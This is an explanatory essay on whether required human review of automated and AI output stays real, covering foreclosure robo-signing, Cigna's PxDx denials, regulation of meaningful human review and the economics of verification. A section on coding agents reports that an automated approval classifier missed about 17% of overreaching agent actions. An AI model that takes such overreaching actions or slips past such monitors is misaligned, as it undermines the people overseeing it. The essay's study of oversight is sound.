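A signer who has read 3,000 of a million documents cannot truthfully certify that each one is correct. The signer can certify the process that produced them, and an honest certificate would state:

- which version of the system produced the documents, and for what kinds of case;
- how many documents people read, and how they chose them;
- how many errors they found, and what share of planted errors they caught;
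- the highest error rate consistent with those results;
- which kinds of document somebody read in full;
- what result would make the signer stop the release.

The last item matters because acceptance sampling works only if someone can reject a batch. If the signer cannot hold back the documents after a bad sample, the sample only shows roughly how many errors went out.

Someone who receives a single letter with a solicitor's name on it will probably assume that the solicitor read it, so the letter should state what the name means. A solicitor who certifies the process is still responsible for the unread letters. Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the SRA reminded solicitors that they remain accountable for their work "regardless of how that work has been prepared". The SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in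 a year.

If something goes wrong, a firm may have to explain what checks, training and supervision it had in place, according to Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice*. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) argues that AI brings closer scrutiny of whether firms can show they controlled their systems. Sampling records would help them show this. But Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) reports that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator has yet provided a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI is effective. A solicitor who certifies a process therefore has to choose an acceptable error rate without knowing whether the regulator would accept it.

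## When does a required approval become a formality?

A solicitor who reads a sample of letters and certifies the process can truthfully describe what was checked, but someone who gives a nominal approval is vouching for a check that never happened. Two American cases show how companies came to collect hundreds of thousands of these nominal approvals. One case involved no AI, and the other involved simple matching software.

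### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, it files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee who knows the loan records confirms what the borrower owes. The employee is supposed to sign in front of a notary. When defaults soared after 2007, the companies that managed the loans needed far more affidavits.

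Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, one of the largest mortgage servicers. Under oath in Florida in December 2009 and in Maine in June 2010, he described signing thousands of documents a month. The press put the figure as high as 10,000, which would leave about a minute for each. He did not read the affidavits in full, check that the exhibits were attached or sign in front of the notary. At Wells Fargo, an employee testified that she signed up to 500 foreclosure papers a day and checked little beyond her own name and title.

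If checking one affidavit against the loan records took 20 minutes, checking 10,000 a month would take about 3,300 hours, or 28 people reviewing for six hours every working day.

David Streitfeld's *From a Maine House, a National Foreclosure Freeze* (New York Times, 2010) describes how the practice came to light. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group, was defending a woman in rural Maine. He doubted that Stephan, a "limited signing officer", could know the details of her loan, so he questioned him under oath. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC over a false affidavit in 2006, but the signing continued.

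In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures. Maine's highest court condemned Stephan's affidavit in 2011, but upheld the trial judge's refusal to hold the lender in contempt. In February 2012 five of the largest loan managers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Borrowers who had lost their homes received about $1,500 each. The settlement required signers to review the records themselves, and barred the companies from paying incentives that encouraged haste over care.

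The lenders maintained, probably correctly, that most of these borrowers had stopped paying, but the affidavits no longer helped anybody find the exceptions. In 2011 federal regulators ordered the companies to hire consultants to re-examine foreclosures file by file. In early 2013, after the reviews had cost well over $1 billion, the regulators ended them for most of the companies and paid borrowers by broad category instead.

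### Cigna's PxDx system

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that doctors employed by the insurer Cigna to review claims had signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list, and Cigna pays if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. According to ProPublica, company documents showed that medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director signed 121,000 of the denials, which would take about 40 hours at that average.

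Cigna's savings depended on fast reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to its list for fast review. It estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A real review of each claim would have cost more than that.

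Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal.

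Cigna called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*). Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The Cigna Group says doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. The review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care.

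### What the court has said so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, which Cigna read as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan.

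The ruling was on whether the lawsuit could proceed, so the judge assumed the patients' account was true. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because they did not answer Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never handled their cases. A nominal approval can therefore break a promise about how the insurer decides, even if the decision itself was right.

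In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Even the review Cigna described would cover the claim form but not the patient's records.

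No court has yet decided who is right. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked in October to represent 3 million people. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

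### Conditions the two cases share

Other people set the volume. Stephan did not choose how many borrowers defaulted, and Cigna's list determined how many claims reached its doctors.

Approving took no effort and had no immediate consequences for the signer, while refusing would have meant opening a file and writing something down. The companies paid for bad approvals, but years later.

The signer also took the blame for delay. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company threatened to fire Debby Day, a medical director who says her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Cigna said it did not use its productivity scores to track individual doctors. The evidence on foreclosure signers is less direct, but the ban on incentives to rush suggests regulators thought pay was part of the problem.

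Finally, errors surfaced late or never, because most borrowers had no lawyer to question the affidavit and most patients pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

Both cases are known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often approval stays careful under the same conditions. Low staffing alone might also explain both. A setting where the signer has more control is a useful comparison.

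### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that newer users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

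Two of the four conditions are weak here, because the user often suffers the consequences of a bad command and there may be no one else to complain about the delay. But the agent does determine how many requests the user gets, and some errors, such as security holes, are discovered late. Users still approve nearly everything, so approval can become routine without pressure from an employer.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which is closer to supervising a worker. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments.

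Asking for approval less often can make each request more useful. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining an agent to a sandbox, an area where it can do little damage, cut requests by 84% in its own use. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and the user rightly refuses 7. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the user refuses 7 of the remaining 16, so the approval rate drops from 93% to 56% and the user has more reason to read each request.

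Anthropic's auto mode uses software to judge approval requests. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported that the software missed about 17% of the overreaching actions in a small test set. The software is worse at catching these actions than a person who reads every request, but better than one who has switched the requests off.

### When a fast approval is sound

A quick signature can be reasonable if somebody checked the work properly beforehand. Cigna partly defends its process this way, saying that its coverage policies rest on peer-reviewed research and that the software only applies them. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, also reject wrongly coded claims automatically, though not on medical grounds.

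If the earlier check is good enough, however, the signature on each item adds little. Signing each denial as though a doctor had considered it also conceals that the denial was based on the list. A doctor could instead certify the list, and the insurer could publish how often an independent reviewer disagrees with the list's results. Van Terheyden's case shows why the list would need such testing, because a rule that required proof of an earlier deficiency blocked the test that would provide it.

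A signer who reads very little can also deter careless work. Suppose a contractor submits 10,000 documents, 5% of them faulty, and the signer reads 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is more than 99%. If the signer can then reject the whole batch or end the contract, the contractor has a reason to check its work before submitting it.

Sign-off works as a deterrent only if the signer opens some documents and can refuse them. Plan stamping, in which a professional seals plans without properly reviewing them, gives the designer nothing to fear. Deterrence also requires a person or company that cares about the consequences. An AI agent does not, but its developer or the employee who set it to work might.

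### How the law defines real review

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. An organisation could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve", so European data protection authorities said in guidance issued in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

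In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 on a bank's refusal to lend to an applicant with a poor credit score. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling stops each company from attributing the decision to the other, but it leaves national courts to determine how strong the reliance has to be.

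The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records, so the definition now mainly determines whether people are entitled to safeguards, such as the chance to contest a decision.

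Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that their overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent, trained people with the necessary authority to oversee it. For most remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

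California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the most specific about what a reviewer must look at. It forbids health insurers to let AI or other software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may issue such a denial, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. California already required a licensed reviewer, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule, but SB 1120 also lists the evidence the reviewer must consider.

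A doctor who had seen only billing codes would have trouble meeting that standard. But state law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many insured Americans. None of these four laws sets a minimum review time or, like the cap on smear slides, a limit on volume. A minimum time would be crude, since some claims take ten seconds and others an hour, but without one a regulator usually has to reconstruct what the reviewer did.

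### Who takes the blame, and who gets the comfort

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but the person protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and they misread the situation.

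A later case fits her account closely. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The approval cases fit Elish's argument less well. Five companies paid for the foreclosure settlement, and the patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed. Blame can reach the employer if a lawyer obtains the records and the employer has money. A person who signs 10,000 affidavits also has months to object, whereas pilots have minutes. The argument is still a good reason to ask whether signers can refuse without losing their jobs, because holding them liable does not make the work safer if they can't.

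Ben Green objects to the requirement itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, as research on automation bias suggests, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

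One reply is that human review does help in some settings. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment were more accurate with AI than without it, and the Swedish mammography trial kept a radiologist on every image. Green's proposal is compatible with these results, since it requires evidence about each use, not an end to human review. A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that the people who would judge an agency's evidence also have limited time, and a public consultation can become as much of a formality as a signature. An advantage of Green's approach is that an agency decides whether to adopt a use of AI far less often than its staff approve individual outputs.

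A third objection is that removing the reviewer may leave the person affected with nobody to talk to. An appeals process can provide that contact, but only for people who appeal. A weak reviewer might also catch an absurd case that the rule-makers did not foresee, and that benefit should be weighed against the false assurance the review gives.

### How to detect a nominal approval

An organisation can record the time a signer spends on each item, count how often the signer overrules the machine, or plant known errors and see whether the signer finds them. Suppose four people each review 1,000 AI decisions, of which 20 are wrong:

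| Reviewer | Time per item | Decisions rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 6 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Approves everything unread | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves each item open, then approves it unread | 6 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves each item open and rejects 20 at random | 6 minutes | 20 | Probably 0 |

A very short approval time is strong evidence that the reviewer did not review the file in that time. An adult reading at 250 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too few to review a patient's file. But a short time does not show that the decision was wrong or that no earlier check took place, and a long time shows only that the item was open. Staff who know that a manager tracks approval times can wait before clicking.

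A low override rate is ambiguous because reviewers rarely overrule an accurate system, but an employer can also suppress overrides. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so a low override rate there would be evidence of their obedience rather than the algorithm's accuracy.

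Reversals on appeal seem more objective, since a second person has looked at the case. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. The plans therefore reversed roughly 10% of all denials, but nobody re-examined the 2.8 million that patients did not appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate can't be applied to all denials. Some reversals also reflect new information rather than an earlier mistake.

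Planting errors comes closest to measuring whether the checking works. A signer who normally catches half of the planted errors would approve ten in a row only about once in 1,000 times. But planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and staff can learn to recognise them. A signer who catches every wrong date can also still miss a wrong judgement. An independent reviewer who examines a random sample of approved items, without seeing the first decision, would help catch wrong judgements, but this means doing part of the work twice.

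These measures also need someone with a reason to act on them. ProPublica reported that Cigna's monthly scorecards already listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. One doctor's 60,000 signatures in a month would have alerted anyone looking for approvals that were only a formality, but Cigna used the scorecards to track speed.

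## Does required review cap what AI can deliver, or does it give way?

The foreclosure signers show that people can keep approving work long after they stop checking it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how often that will happen as AI produces more.

Some expect review to limit output, because people can't use work until somebody has checked it. Others expect commercial pressure to push unchecked work through. Still others think the limit is temporary because software will take over the checking. The economist Pascual Restrepo comes close to this third view, with a model in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reject the third view and combine the other two. They expect AI output to grow enormously, but they expect the amount people can verify to limit how much of it is useful.

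### Cheap to make, expensive to check

In Catalini and colleagues' model, every task has two costs. Simplified, they are

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges / expert's experience

A firm uses AI for a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. It checks the result only if verifying costs less than the most it is willing to spend on a check. This gives four kinds of task:

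| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Computing power grows quickly, so AI can do more and more tasks. Verification depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly, so few tasks become easier to verify. More and more work therefore ends up in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do a task but people can't easily check the result.

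A firm may still release this work unchecked because it bears only part of the loss from errors. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain an error that does $10,000 of damage, and that a $60 check would catch it. Each check prevents $100 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if customers bear three quarters of the damage, the check saves the firm only $25, and the firm does better by skipping it.

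Hiring better checkers may not help much. A check that takes an expert three hours at $100 an hour costs $300. An expert who works twice as fast would do it for $150 at the same wage, but if scarcity has raised that expert's wage to $250 an hour, the check costs $375.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. They cite a 2025 study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers. But the economist Li Gan points out in *Execution and Evaluation* that many of these jobs also suit remote work. The estimated effect of AI shrank sharply in a study that accounted for both factors. A shortage of senior reviewers would appear only when the missing juniors would have become senior, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

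The model assumes that unverified AI labour adds nothing to useful output, so its conclusion that verification limits useful output follows partly from that assumption. In practice, unreviewed work is often fine. At the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of code changes went without human review, with no obvious fall in quality.

The model also assumes that work costs more to check when it takes longer to learn whether the work was right. That makes sense for an investment that may take years to fail, but a radiologist can read a mammogram quickly even though a missed cancer may not appear for two years. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting experience reduce the cost, but they do not estimate the reduction for any profession.

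They are also pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Shared blind spots are plausible when copies of one AI model check each other, but less so when software looks up a citation in a database or runs a test with a known answer. Their model includes a penalty for shared errors, but they don't measure it.

### How much of the work gets checked

Gan's model puts the mix of human and automated checking into one formula:

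share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

The share of required checking that gets done depends on the share software can do (m), the reviewers' available time (V), the human time each output needs (κ), and the number of outputs (G). It cannot exceed 100%. If software does 20% of the checking and people cover half of the rest, 60% gets done. If the number of outputs then doubles, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share that gets done falls to 40%. If software can do all the checking, that share stays at 100% at any volume.

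Whether required review caps output depends on how the checking is divided between software and people. Suppose software can clear 20 of 100 documents by itself, and people have time to check 40 of the other 80. If the number of documents doubles to 200, software clears 40 and people still check 40. Checked documents increase from 60 to 80, and unchecked ones from 40 to 120. An organisation that releases only checked work still delivers a third more, while one that releases everything releases three times as much unchecked work.

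If every document needs a human check as well as a software one, people who can review 50 documents will finish 50 whether there are 100 or 200 waiting. Output can't grow until they get faster or the organisation hires more of them.

By the same formula, automated checking would have to clear a growing share of documents as volume rises to make the limit temporary. If software clears 20% of 100 documents, people review the other 80. If the volume quadruples to 400, software has to clear 80% to leave people the same 80. If it quadruples again to 1,600, software has to clear 95%. Clearing that share is realistic when the check is of arithmetic or whether a cited case exists, but much harder when it is whether a building design suits the client.

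Gan says the formula describes capacity, not the error rate of unchecked outputs. The formula also doesn't account for which outputs people choose to check. A team that checks the riskiest 40% of outputs may prevent more harm than one that checks a random 60%.

### When volume grows faster than accuracy

Better AI would reduce the damage from unchecked work, but Hiroki Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that it can still leave society with more errors. In his example, applications to a review agency triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise from 20 (2% of 1,000 approvals) to 30 (1% of 3,000).

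The agency also approves 2,970 useful applications instead of 980. Naito replies that where errors are severe or irreversible, people should decide what to tolerate by the absolute number of failures. That rule is reasonable for something that could cause a disaster, but it is less convincing for medicines, because patients are also harmed when a useful one never reaches them.

His wider argument is that if the work grows by a steady percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds their capacity. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers covers only 2.6 years of growth (ln 2 / ln 1.3).

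Naito limits this argument to fields where anybody can submit work, errors can do severe harm, software can't establish correctness, and a person or organisation is accountable. Patents, court filings and scientific peer review meet these conditions, but a hospital's own scans don't, because AI doesn't increase the number of patients. He calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. Growth of 30% a year also can't continue forever.

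Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites a 2017 study of US examiners whose promotions cut the hours they got for each application. They still had to examine every application, but after promotion they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents were on average less likely to be valid. In December 2025 the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. The increase may be temporary, but examiners cannot handle many such months at the same standard.

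### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

Even reviewers with enough time need an incentive to review carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by the school's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what employers have to pay for that care. Their result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox, is that keeping a person vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

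A simplified version shows why. An employer usually can't see whether a reviewer read a document, only whether the result was right. Suppose the employer pays a bonus b for each correct result, the AI makes an error with probability p, and a careful reviewer catches every error. Checking then raises the chance of the bonus only by p, because the result would have been right anyway the rest of the time. If checking costs the reviewer effort worth c, the reviewer will bother only when

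p × b ≥ c, or b ≥ c / p

If the effort is worth $5, the bonus has to be $50 per item when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $500 at 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. The employer would pay it on almost every item, including the many that needed no correction.

According to Wharton, a rational employer might delay the better AI, rely on it without supervision and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The choice depends on how much a failure costs the firm, which can explain why review limits the use of AI in one firm and disappears in another.

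The result depends on employers paying for accuracy. Threatening a penalty costs an employer much less than paying a bonus, because a careful signer never has to pay the penalty. A surgeon or engineer who could lose a licence worth far more than $5,000 might check every item without a bonus. But a penalty works only if the signer expects someone to find the error, and the lawyers who filed invented cases evidently did not expect that.

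An employer can also pay reviewers for finding planted errors instead of the AI's own rare mistakes. Suppose it plants errors in 5% of items and pays $100 for each one the reviewer finds. Checking an item then earns $5 on average, which is enough to make checking worthwhile, and the cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a related method, sentinel auditing, in which the reviewer's incentive depends on how often the employer audits, not on how often the AI fails. In that model, the employer can sustain the reviewer's effort at a finite cost even as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

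Paying reviewers more has limits, though. In the visual search experiments, larger rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity still had a larger effect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds to this kind of model the possibility that reviewers misjudge how capable the AI is. Someone who believes that the AI never fails would see no point in looking for errors, whatever the bonus. Wharton suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

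### Far more code, a few more releases

The best test of whether human work limits AI's output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

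The study covered tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the output of developers who adopted all three, relative to what they would otherwise have produced.

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
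| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human stages hold back the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next. At zero, more output can't make up for the shortage at all, and above 1 it does so easily.

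In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A while the human effort at the next stage stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 means that the next stage grows by

(θ / A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, an increase of 2.8 times raises the next stage by 24%, and an unlimited increase would raise it by only 26%. On that assumption, developers already have nearly all the benefit that faster coding can give them, and further gains must come from the later stages.

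The calculation holds human effort fixed, though Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their time in practice. Developers who spend less time writing code could spend more on review, which would raise the limit.

### How much of the gap is review?

Demirer and colleagues' model treats review, coordination and design decisions as one human input, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from review. In the table, the multiple falls most between lines of code and files, before a colleague would normally see the work. Part of that fall may be because AI code is wordy. The multiple also falls from 2.5 to 1.3 between pull requests, which colleagues review, and releases.

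Part of that second fall may not be due to any obstacle. A developer who makes two and a half times as many changes to one program has still worked on one program. If the team releases a new version every month, each release will contain more changes.

Testing and integration (making separate changes work together) also happen between a pull request and a release. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) attributes the gap to testing, integration, review, release work and demand. Coordination may matter too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites one study in which open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more coordination, and another in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity.

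Weak demand is probably part of the explanation. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose, though only a little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Faster review would not give these apps more users. Developers who expect few users also have little reason to finish and release an app.

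*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. The company's measures of how quickly and reliably organisations delivered software did not improve. Review seems to have slowed these teams down, but it can't have been a firm cap if they merged nearly twice as many changes.

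Review therefore probably explains some of the gap in software, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could compare projects that require a colleague's approval with similar projects that don't. If review is the main obstacle, AI should increase releases much more where no approval is needed. The comparison should be possible because many public projects have a single developer.

### What makes review hold

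Review has limited output in some fields and given way in others. Four conditions help to explain the difference: who bears the loss, how soon errors show, whether a regulator counts the work, and whether software can check it.

| Work | Who bears the loss | When errors show | Does a regulator count? | What software can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical smears | Patient | Often years later | Yes, slides and hours | Part of the slide reading | The cap held, with some breaches |
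| Anaesthesia under Medicare | Patient | Often within minutes | Yes, operations at once | Little of the physician's role | The cap on full payment held |
| Company software | Company and customers | Days to years | Usually not | Many faults | Human review became less common |
| Court filings | Client, and the lawyer if caught | When somebody looks up the case | No | Whether a case exists | Some lawyers stopped checking |
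| Cigna's denials | Patient | Only if the patient appeals | No | Billing codes | 1.2 seconds each, a figure Cigna disputes |

Whether required review holds seems to depend most on whether reviewers' work must be counted. Patients bear the loss from both a misread smear and a wrong insurance denial, and both errors can stay hidden, but only the smear laboratory has to record how many items each person handled and how long they took. The legal tests of real human review set no figure for either, so a company can decide that its reviewers are doing enough until a court examines their work.

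A numerical limit protects the quality of review only if it is low enough. The laboratory staff who missed more abnormal smears when they worked faster were still within the federal limit. AI can also weaken a limit that counts the wrong thing. For example, if a state caps how many physician assistants a doctor supervises, AI can still let each assistant see more patients.

Bearing the loss does less to keep reviewers careful than might be expected. People who use coding agents often suffer from a bad command themselves, yet their approvals can still become routine. Liability has more effect on a firm that can calculate the cost. In the example of the $60 check, a law that made the firm pay the whole $10,000 would make checking worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability and insurance for this reason.

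Even easily detected errors are caught only when somebody looks for them. An opposing lawyer can find an invented case in minutes and has a strong incentive to look, but many invented cases probably go unnoticed. A court that automatically looked up every citation would catch most of them, whether or not the lawyers checked.

These five examples are not a fair sample, because journalists and courts tend to notice review when it fails. They also differ in many other ways, including money. Still, they suggest that required review limits output mainly when somebody outside the organisation can check whether the review took place.

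### More reviewers, smaller changes or higher fees

AI can free developers' time for review, even if hiring more reviewers looks hopeless by Naito's arithmetic. Suppose ten developers each spend 30 hours a week writing code and 8 reviewing it. If AI halves the writing time, they gain 150 hours, which could raise their total review time from 80 hours to 230, almost three times as much. At He and colleagues' company, lines of code per developer rose about 2.4 times, so developers could have kept reviewing at the old pace if AI had saved as much time as in this example and managers had set it aside for review.

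This works less well where drafters can't legally sign. A paralegal whom AI frees from drafting can't take over a lawyer's signature.

Some fields can require people who submit work to review other people's submissions. ICLR, a large AI research conference, has kept about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite the growth in submissions, according to *Execution and Evaluation*. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated. Papers may still not be getting enough scrutiny, despite the steady number of reviews.

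Reviewers want smaller changes because they are easier to understand. In the Faros data, heavy AI users merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger. If that average applies to the merged ones, reviewers had about five times as many lines to read (1.98 × 2.54). Splitting a large change into parts makes it easier to follow, but the total number of lines falls only if authors submit less code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes giving the AI tighter specifications so that it produces less code with fewer defects.

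Higher fees could discourage careless submissions and pay for more reviewers. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth. After it introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept about the same breadth of protection, so examiners may not have had much less to assess. In the United States, where fees are high for extra claims but low for extra length, applicants have written longer descriptions for two decades.

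Naito objects that a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. He prefers to limit how many submissions each verified person can make, and to require a wait from anyone who wants to exceed the limit. In 2026, a large archive of research preprints limited each person to two submissions a month. But limits can meet legal resistance. The US patent office adopted a cap on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

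Naito treats fees mainly as a deterrent, but they can also pay for the checking. If submitters paid the full cost of reviewing their work, the money for reviewers would grow as fast as the number of submissions. The limit would then be the number of qualified people willing to review, and a field that needs years to train them would still have a queue.
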